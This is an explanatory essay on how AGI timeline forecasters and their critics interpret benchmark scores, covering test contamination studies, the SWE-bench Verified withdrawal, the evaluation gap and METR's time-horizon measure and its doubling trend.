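# Why short-timeline forecasters treat benchmark progress as evidence of general capability

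## The inference from test scores to general capability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Short-timeline forecasters expect it within a few years, mostly because AI systems have become steadily more capable as companies put more computing power and research effort into them. Much of their evidence comes from benchmarks, which are tests that researchers use to compare AI models. Scores on many of these tests have climbed from near the bottom to near the top within a few years. Critics of short timelines mostly accept the scores but doubt that a model with a high score on a test can do much besides the test.

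### How benchmarks work and why they wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, consists of multiple-choice questions with four possible answers each, covering history, law, genetics, computer science and dozens of other subjects. A program feeds the questions to the model, compares its choices with the answer key and reports the percentage correct. Random guessing gives a score of about 25%.

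Researchers usually score a programming task by running the model's code against automatic tests, and a mathematics problem by comparing the result with a known answer. Tasks like these are verifiable, meaning that a computer can check the result quickly and without anyone's judgement. A business plan can't be checked this way, so people or another AI model must grade it. The score also depends on how long the model may think and on its scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions, so strictly speaking it applies to a model in a particular set-up.

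A model may also have seen the test before, because models learn from enormous quantities of internet text and many benchmarks' questions and answers are on the internet. Researchers guard against this with held-out tests, whose questions or answers are not in the training data because the makers kept them secret or wrote them after the data was collected.

Even a sound benchmark eventually saturates, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) traces this process on MMLU. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, scored 32.4%, and GPT-3, the best model when the test came out, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, but scores barely rose after that, to 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the practical ceiling is near 93%, and the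 small differences between the leading models could be noise. Hendrycks then helped write a harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam. The best model scored 13.4% when the test appeared in early 2025, and by April 2026 the leader, Google's Gemini 3.1, had reached 44.7%.

Gemini scored 44.7% on the new test, almost the same as GPT-3's 43.9% on the old one, though the two models are six years apart. Raw percentages from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared directly. Two organisations have built scales that can compare models across years. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from dozens of benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

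Researchers constantly replace old benchmarks with new ones made of questions that current models fail, so a low initial score is weak evidence of what AI can't do. Forecasters put more weight on how scores change afterwards. People who distrusted the old tests wrote harder and more realistic ones, and scores rose on most of those as well. A sceptic can conclude from the same history that each beaten test turned out not to require general ability, and the history alone can't settle which interpretation is right.

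### Four claims between a score and AGI

Getting from a chart of scores to a forecast of AGI takes four claims:

1. The scores reflect real ability. A model that does well on a test can do that kind of task, and has not merely memorised answers or found a shortcut.
2. The abilities rise together. Models that get better at mathematics and programming also get better at other intellectual tasks, including ones that nobody tests.
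3. Ability on tests carries over to work, where instructions are vague, other people are involved and nobody has prepared an answer key.
4. The trend will continue far enough to matter.

The following discussion covers the first three claims. The claim about the trend depends on them, because extending a line on a chart only forecasts what the chart measures. In Lee's extrapolation, for example, if METR's time horizon keeps doubling every six or seven months, then some time in 2027 models will complete tasks that take a person a week, and in 2028 they will complete tasks that take a month. But METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, so even someone who fully accepts the extrapolation needs the other claims to conclude anything about lawyers or managers.

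Whether the trend will last also depends on money, electricity and chips. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, expects AI to absorb so much of the world's chip production by 2030 that companies will no longer be able to scale up at the present rate. Such a limit would greatly affect forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but it wouldn't show whether the tests measure general capability.

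Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, also lists what he considers the four biggest disagreements between people who expect superintelligence around 2028 and people who expect it fifteen or more years from now. The two groups disagree about how broad a range of skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without human help, and about whether current models lack something essential, such as original insight or the ability to learn from few examples. They also disagree about how much training on verifiable tasks improves performance on other tasks, and about whether automating AI research would speed it up much if researchers still had to wait for computing power. None of these disagreements is about whether scores on existing tests will rise.

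### Who holds which view

The forecasters differ more than their shared label suggests, partly because each tends to forecast their own milestone rather than AGI itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong competition record, work at the AI Futures Project. They are best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in the year they then thought most likely, though their medians (the dates by which they gave it even odds of arriving) were somewhat later. Their main milestone is now the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in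 three months, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that there was a 10% chance AI would take over nearly all AI research by the end of the year. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation, put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from around 15%. Both have also forecast a weaker milestone, when an AI company would do better to fire all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. Greenblatt's median is early 2031 and Cotra's is early 2030. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours argued in 2025 that AI would either have transformative effects by around 2030 or slow down markedly, and gave the two outcomes roughly equal odds.

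On the other side, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did. Part of their reasoning appears in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan. An AI agent that books travel has to learn from its failures under real conditions. Collecting those failures takes time, and customers may not want to be test subjects.

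François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, objects to a different part of the argument. He distinguishes skill from intelligence, because a system can be very good at tasks it has practised and still be slow to learn new ones. His puzzles are easy for most people, and he designed them so that memorised knowledge would help as little as possible. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, has argued that each gain in intelligence is disproportionately harder than the last, so AI systems that help build their successors need not set off a runaway increase in intelligence. His argument is mainly about how long the trend can last.

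Short-timeline forecasters and sceptics both use data from METR and Epoch AI, which belong to neither camp. METR publishes the time-horizon chart that forecasters cite most often, but its own staff have warned against reading it too closely (METR's David Rein called it "extremely noisy"). Sceptics often cite METR's 2025 randomised trial, in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI than without it. A later METR trial suggested the opposite but had methodological problems, and 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* reports that Cotra wants many more such trials because the results so far are mixed. Epoch AI's index is an input to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, yet Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* sharply criticises using benchmarks to judge how soon AI will automate jobs.

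### Two objections that are easy to confuse

Most of the case against the forecasters rests on two objections. The first is the jagged frontier, which means that AI is strong at some tasks and weak at others that look equally hard to people. This counts against the claim that abilities rise together. The second is the evaluation gap, the difference between what people would expect of a model from its benchmark scores and what it achieves in real work, which counts against the claim that ability on tests carries over.

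Suppose an accountancy firm tries out two models. The first scores about 90% on each of three tests: tax law, arithmetic and reading scanned receipts. In the office it is nearly useless, because clients send incomplete papers, contradict themselves and forget to mention that they moved house, and the model doesn't ask for what is missing or unclear. Its abilities are even, but its evaluation gap, the difference between its test scores and its performance at work, is large. The second model scores 95% on tax law and 30% on receipts, and its performance in the office matches those scores. Its abilities are jagged, but it has no evaluation gap. The firm could use it for tax law right away, provided a person reads the receipts.

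The gap is also visible in real cases, though less clearly. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark consists of realistic, well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions, written by experienced professionals. Wiblin reports that by July 2026, graders preferred the human expert's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time, although the graders in these later rounds were AI models. Meanwhile, Andon Labs had put AI agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Both opened and served customers, but the shop's bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, and the café's fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Two businesses are a tiny sample, and most cafés that people open also fail, but it would be hard to guess those balances from the GDPval scores.

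Both objections probably stem from verifiable tasks, meaning those that a computer can check. AI companies can train a model on such tasks automatically by rewarding the attempts that pass the check. Greenblatt points out that the model can also run the tests itself as it works, find its mistakes and try again, so a bad decision rarely ruins the whole task. He thinks that judgement in less clear-cut cases is improving substantially more slowly. That would explain much of the jaggedness. Benchmark makers also favour verifiable tasks, because they need cheap, reliable scoring. Their tests therefore over-represent the kind of task on which AI improves fastest and under-represent the office work that Lee describes, where goals shift halfway through and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether anyone did the job well.

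### How literally the forecasters take the scores

Few short-timeline forecasters predict the year of AGI just by extending a benchmark trend, though critics sometimes describe them that way. When METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that she did not take the figure literally. METR had very few long tasks, had often guessed how long people would need for them, and gave a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. She found it more persuasive that, of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time.

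The AI Futures Project now relies less on its best-known method, forecasting from time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that the method has "huge weaknesses", among them that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They now give most weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. Greenblatt changed his mind in 2026 partly because of large software projects he had given to AI agents. He estimates that the agents did three to twelve months' worth of useful work on them, though the code quality was low and the agents set some priorities poorly. Even so, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he expected the company's prediction to have clearly failed by mid-2027.

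So the forecasters discount test scores, but how much to discount them remains an open question. Their record suggests that they can err in either direction. Cotra reviewed her forecasts for 2025 and found that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark and badly underestimated the AI companies' revenue, the opposite of what one would expect from someone who gave test results too much weight. She then predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. By March she considered that much too low, and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

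## Whether scores hold up on questions the models have not seen

The forecasters begin by claiming that a high score reflects ability, but the score might partly reflect memory if the test's questions or answers were in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Contamination clearly happens, and the dispute is about how much of the rise in scores it explains.

### How test questions get into training data

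When a model has already seen a benchmark's questions, the cause is often an exact copy in its training data. Benchmark makers post their questions and answers in a public code repository, and the programs that collect web pages for training pick up the files. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that other people soon copy a new benchmark into further repositories, forums and datasets. A developer who excludes the original file may therefore still collect the copies.

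*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists some less direct routes. Blog posts and teaching materials explain the solutions. Practice questions used for fine-tuning, a later stage of training on smaller and more selective data, can closely resemble test items. Some developers also add test items on purpose to raise their leaderboard rank. For programming tests, the answers may be older than the test, because benchmark makers often build tasks from bugs that programmers have already fixed in public projects.

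Developers try to filter benchmark questions out of their training data. For the open K2-Horizon models, they searched for documents that shared runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) with benchmark questions, and removed the close matches. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that contamination affected at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data, or about one in 3,800. Even so small a share could matter, because a single document can contain an entire benchmark. This kind of search also misses paraphrased or translated questions.

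### Comparing an old test with a new twin

Most leading AI companies keep their training data secret, as *Test of Time* (2025) notes, so outsiders have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour. One way is to write a new test with the same kind of questions as an old one, at the same difficulty, and see whether the score drops. Another is to compare the model's scores on problems from before its training cutoff, the date its training data ends, with its scores on later problems. Both methods overstate contamination if the new questions are harder.

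Researchers can also test directly whether a model has memorized a benchmark. They hide one of the answer options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. Understanding the question doesn't usually reveal which wrong answers its author made up, so a model that often reproduces them has probably seen the test. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all filled in the hidden option correctly substantially more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated ones. So even leading models have probably seen some of the older tests.

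The classic twin test is GSM1k, which was modeled on GSM8k, a 2021 set of school-mathematics word problems that many developers used to measure reasoning. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 similar problems without AI help and kept them private. To check that the new problems matched the old ones in style and difficulty, they asked people to pick out the one new problem from a set of five. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In a separate trial, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in fifteen minutes, so the new test was perhaps slightly easier. Two models trained on data from before GSM8k existed also did about equally well on both tests.

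Some newer models scored lower on problems they had not seen. The largest drop was 8 points, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

| Model | Old test (GSM8k) | New test (GSM1k) |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% |
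| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% |

Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored about 6 points lower on the new test than on the old one. With this many problems, luck typically accounts for a difference of about 2 points, so the drop is very probably real. Suppose that memorised answers caused all of it. Let *t* be the share of problems the model can solve without memorised answers and *m* the share whose answers it has memorised. Memory only helps with problems the model would otherwise get wrong, so the score on the old test should be *t* + *m*(1 − *t*). Phi-2 scored 0.566 on the old test and 0.504 on the new one, which gives *t* = 0.504 and *m* ≈ 0.125. On that assumption, Phi-2 had memorised about one answer in eight, but it still kept nearly nine tenths of its score on problems it had never seen.

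The same formula shows that the method can miss memorisation in strong models. If GPT-4o had also memorised one answer in eight, its score would have risen by only 0.9 points, because it could solve nearly all the problems anyway. A test of about a thousand questions can't detect a gap that small. The flat results for strong models therefore can't rule out contaminated training data, but they do show that these models didn't need memorised answers, which matters more to the forecasters.

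Zhang and colleagues tend to agree. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and they thought it unlikely that the company had removed the test questions from the training data of just one model. They also doubted that leaked questions explained all the drops. Models that assigned higher probability to the old test's wording, a sign that they had been trained on it, tended to drop more, but the correlation was only 0.36. One mathematics model had a very large drop but showed little sign of having been trained on the questions. Its developers may have trained it on similar problems, which can inflate a score without any leak. The size of the drops also depended on how the models were tested. Phi-2's shrank from 6.3 to 3.4 points with a different prompt.

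### Signs of memory in current models

The models in that study are long obsolete, and recent results for some newer ones look worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) repeated an experiment with MaxxBench, a set of 89 altered tasks from DeepSWE, a coding test then only about half a year old. Some alterations are small, such as requiring lower-case file names. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

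These drops of 13 to 16 points are roughly twice the largest drop on GSM1k. This may be partly because the altered tasks are harder. Zhang's team could check whether GSM1k was harder by testing models too old to have seen GSM8k, but the repeat of the MaxxBench experiment covered only two models, both recent enough to have trained on the original tasks. The drops are still a reason not to take such scores at face value, since a programmer who can do a task should normally be able to do it with lower-case file names.

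*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also describes more direct signs of memorisation. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, grades models with hidden checks. While solving 63 of the tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules for nine of them that were in the hidden checks but not in its instructions. The previous version, Kimi K3, did so for one. Researchers separately asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list the instructions for a task about harmonising a melody in the style of Bach. It listed the four vocal ranges used in the hidden checks, though the instructions gave none. A musician could guess those ranges at least roughly, so this example is weaker evidence than the difference between the two versions.

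The worst case is Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a base model, meaning it has been through only the first and largest stage of training. When researchers gave it a test question and let it keep writing after its answer, it often wrote out the next questions in the test with their correct answers, and in one case it reproduced a typing error from the original. Over many runs it recited 96% of HumanEval, an old programming test, and 80% of GSM8k. When the researchers gave no credit for recited questions, its average score across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first to last among four models. Two of the other three lost less than 2 points.

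That correction is deliberately harsh, because it assumes that the model could not have solved any of the recited questions. A milder correction, based on the published figures, compares ERNIE's overall GSM8k score of 91% with its score of about 86% on the one-fifth of questions it never recited. This gap of about five points is in the same range as those of the worst models in 2024. But a model that can recite four-fifths of a test has probably seen the rest as well, so its true ability could be lower than either figure, and the old tests are no longer informative for this model.

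### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

The strongest evidence against the scores comes from OpenAI, which has good reason to want people to believe them. In 2024 it released SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench with 500 expert-screened tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, and this became a standard measure of programming ability. For each task, the model gets a bug report and the code from before programmers fixed the bug, and it passes if its changes satisfy tests it can't see. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

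One reason was that some tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used another name failed. Other tests were too broad, such as one that checked for three repairs when the bug report described only one.

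The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that fixed every bug as described but failed all the faulty tests would score about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so models had little room left to improve by fixing bugs as described. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the institute's own runs of the test, gives an earlier and much lower estimate, that 5–10% of tasks are bad, though it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

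The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled when the project had introduced the parameter. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about each task, varying its approach over as many as 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task in some cases. Gemini once did so from only the task's identification number.

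The two faults are worse together than either is alone. Without inside knowledge, a model can pass a faulty test only by luck, so near the top of the scale models gain points by having seen the answers. OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. It published examples of recall but didn't estimate how many points recall added. The 31 suspicious successes would be about 6% of the benchmark, which gives a rough idea of the size of the effect, although remembered fixes may have helped on ordinary tasks too.

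Some of what a model remembers about these projects is legitimate knowledge. A programmer who has used a piece of software for years also knows what changed in each version, and is better at the job for it. But the benchmark score doesn't show whether a model used such knowledge or a memorised answer. Models may also find the answer during the test, which NIST, the US standards agency, calls solution contamination. To prevent this, Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes each project's later history, which contains the human fix.

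The withdrawal weakens some of the forecasters' evidence, but it mainly discredits the small gains near the top of the benchmark, because OpenAI still believes that the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress at first. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning turned up some leaks there too, but they were rarer, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

### Scores on newer and private tests

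If models scored well mostly by remembering answers, they should do badly on a new test, and newer models should do no better on it than older ones. DeepSWE tested this in May 2026, before developers had time to train on it. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 56% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 32%. GPT-5.5 therefore outperformed GPT-5.4 on a test that was new to both. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro, solved nothing on DeepSWE. VentureBeat suspected that the older tests were contaminated, but DeepSWE is also harder, which alone could bring a weak model's score down to zero.

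Contests are a cleaner check because the organisers write new problems and keep them secret until the day. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Private test sets offer similar protection for other kinds of work. OpenAI makes this argument for GDPval, its benchmark of privately written professional tasks.

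Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, tested models on newly published text instead of questions. They collected text that people had published in July 2026, including news, fiction, scientific papers and computer code, and measured how well 80 open base models predicted it. At each point in a text, a model gives a probability *p* to the word or piece of a word that comes next, which adds −log₂ *p* bits to its total. A probability of one half adds 1 bit and a probability of one eighth adds 3, so better predictions give a lower total. Dividing the total by the text's original size gives a score that is comparable across models. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 6.0%, and one of the smallest scored close to 10%.

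The team then gave the same models MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020 whose questions have had years to leak into training data. The ranking was much the same, with a rank correlation of −0.88 (negative because a lower prediction score is better), so MMLU still puts these models in roughly the right order. But the models range from under 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to more than 30 billion, and larger models tend to do better on almost any measure. The correlation could therefore easily be this high even if particular models had inflated scores. The study also doesn't cover the largest commercial systems, whose base models aren't available.

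### Whether leaks distort rankings and trends

Forecasters care more about changes in scores than about their level, so a leak of benchmark questions that raised every model's score equally would do little harm to their forecasts. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested part of this argument by comparing the usual rankings of public models with rankings on paraphrased questions. They found a correlation of 0.997 between the two. Contamination favoured one model enough to threaten the ranking in only three of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark.

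However, paraphrasing may not remove the advantage of having seen a question. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) invented 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers and nothing to indicate which was right, so a model that hadn't seen the answers would get 25%. Singh trained two copies of each model, gave each copy the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared how the copies did on the same task. Having seen the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points on the original tasks and by 3.2 to 10.3 points on reworded ones. This weakens Xiao and Cheng's main comparison, since paraphrased questions would leave much of the contamination in place. Xiao and Cheng also checked the rankings against a second set of synthetic questions, where the correlation was still 0.972. But they acknowledge that their method can't detect contamination that is the same for all models and under-detects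 it in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and include most of today's best models.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports how much a deliberate leak of test questions raised a small model's scores. When trained on 10,000 ordinary practice examples and three complete copies of six benchmarks, the model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% when trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. A third version, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples with no deliberate leaks, averaged 61.2%. At least for this model, the additional practice raised scores more than the leak did.

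None of these experiments measures how contamination affects the trend over time that forecasters extrapolate. A ranking can stay the same while the distances between the models grow. If the best models in three successive years deserve scores of 40%, 60% and 80%, and leaks add 5 points to each score, the measured rise is still 40 points. If leaks instead add nothing in the first year, 5 points in the second and 10 in the third, the measured rise is 50 points, and progress looks 25% faster than it was. Growing contamination is a realistic worry, because Al-Lawati and colleagues cite evidence that it increased over time, and the November 2026 results for Kimi suggest the same.

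Combining many benchmarks offers partial protection against leaked test questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and applies it to 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. A leak in one benchmark has a limited effect on the combined score, and users can drop benchmarks they distrust or give them less weight. Dropping SWE-bench Verified would be easy, because on its own it predicted METR's time horizons worse than guessing the average, while the combined scale accounted for 85% of the variation. But the index would not help if newer models had seen more of most of the tests. To guard against that, forecasters have to rely on tests that are newer than the models.

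### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem is the extreme case of a question whose answer is not in the training data, because nobody knows the answer. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

On 24 November, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One concerns linear programming, the task of finding the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, when all the costs and limits are simple sums. Researchers already had efficient methods, but the guaranteed limit on the number of steps depended on how many digits the numbers in the problem had. The new method is efficient however long the numbers are.

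The other solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Geometrically, the possible plans in a linear programming problem form a many-sided solid, and a well-known method moves along its edges from corner to corner. The conjecture held that a reasonably short path of edges joins any two corners. The AI's disproof passed Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

No model could have memorised these proofs, so AI can do mathematics that goes well beyond recalling answers. The models could draw on a vast published literature of partial results and techniques, as mathematicians do. Together with the results on new tests and contests, the proofs make it very hard to argue that the best models' high scores in mathematics and programming come mostly from memory.

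The three famous successes don't make any particular benchmark score accurate. A model that can prove a new theorem may still have memorised half of an old school-mathematics test, and the strongest models' results don't show that weaker models can do more than recite benchmark answers. The three successes also don't give a success rate, because failed attempts on other problems get much less attention.

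Above all, the proofs don't show that the ability is general. AI improves fastest on verifiable tasks such as proofs, so a system could have produced the same proofs without being any better than its predecessors at running a café.

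## How task length became the main measure

Even when a score reflects real ability, a rise in the score doesn't show how much that ability has grown. Suppose a mathematics test contains fifty school exercises and fifty research problems. A model that goes from 40 points to 50 has become a little better at school exercises, while one that goes from 50 to 60 has begun to solve research problems, which is a far bigger step. How much improvement a ten-point gain represents depends on which questions the test includes.

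Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the lack of a unit for capability undermines most claims about the speed of AI progress. Calling progress exponential, or a new model a big leap, requires an interval scale, on which every step is the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. In Lewis's view, AI capability has no such scale. Researchers measure things related to capability, and that relation may be uneven enough to make steady progress look like a leap on a chart, or the reverse.

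METR responded by measuring AI by the time people need to do the same work. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) cite a precedent in education, the Lexile framework for reading, which also ties an abstract test score to something people can interpret.

### Timing people, then models

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a collection of 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some, such as looking up a fact, take a person seconds or minutes, and the longest take up to about 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and an automatic scorer that checks whether an attempt succeeded.

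Human contractors do the tasks first. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. A task typically gets about four human attempts. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For times of 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes.

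To test a model, METR's staff first choose a scaffold by trying the model on a small practice set, then launch six independent runs on every task in the main set. The runs should in theory take about a day, but the evaluation takes one to two weeks or more because software breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to check suspicious runs.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, according to this formula:

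P(success) = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls with each doubling of task length. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the value in the brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. METR fits *h* and β to each model's record of successes and failures.

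Suppose a model has a horizon of 2 hours and β is 0.6. An 8-hour task is two doublings longer, so the value in the brackets is −1.2, and the chance of success is σ(−1.2), or about 23%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which σ(*x*) is 0.8. This happens when *x* is about 1.39, and 1.39 divided by 0.6 is 2.3, so the task has to be 2.3 doublings shorter than 2 hours, or about 24 minutes.

These numbers are close to METR's original estimates for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and, as tdo (2025) noted on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform*, 25 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.56.

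People who need very reliable work might prefer a 99% horizon, which in the example would be only about 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish one because measuring such a short horizon would require many more very short tasks. These are hard to design and time, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

### What a two-hour horizon means

A model's horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long a person would take, so a model with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier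 ones.

METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, because its contractors haven't seen the code before. Someone who has worked on the project for years would probably finish sooner. The tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR therefore warns that an 8-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI can do a day of a professional's work, and it expects horizons for other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal research tasks.

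The 50% success rate is also ambiguous. An erratic model might have an even chance at every two-hour task, while a consistent one might always solve half of the tasks and never the others. METR would fit the same curve to both. Running each task twice would distinguish them, since the erratic model would pass both runs on 25% of tasks and the consistent model on 50%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes the related argument that horizon curves can't identify the rate at which an agent fails as it works through a task, and that repeated runs can, but only under assumptions that METR's data don't verify.

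Real models are in between, but closer to the consistent kind. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same outcome throughout, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. So a user whose agent has failed at a two-hour task will often gain little by running it again.

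### The trend since 2019

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2, the earliest model measured, had a horizon of about two seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 for Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. The number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, including those below. The brackets contain 95% error ranges, which reflect random variation in the runs and the choice of tasks.

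| Model | Horizon on the old tasks (minutes) | Horizon on the new tasks (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

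The doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, partly because METR had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest models. But it shortened from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. Over a year, a doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6, one of 131 days by about 7, and one of 89 days by about 17.

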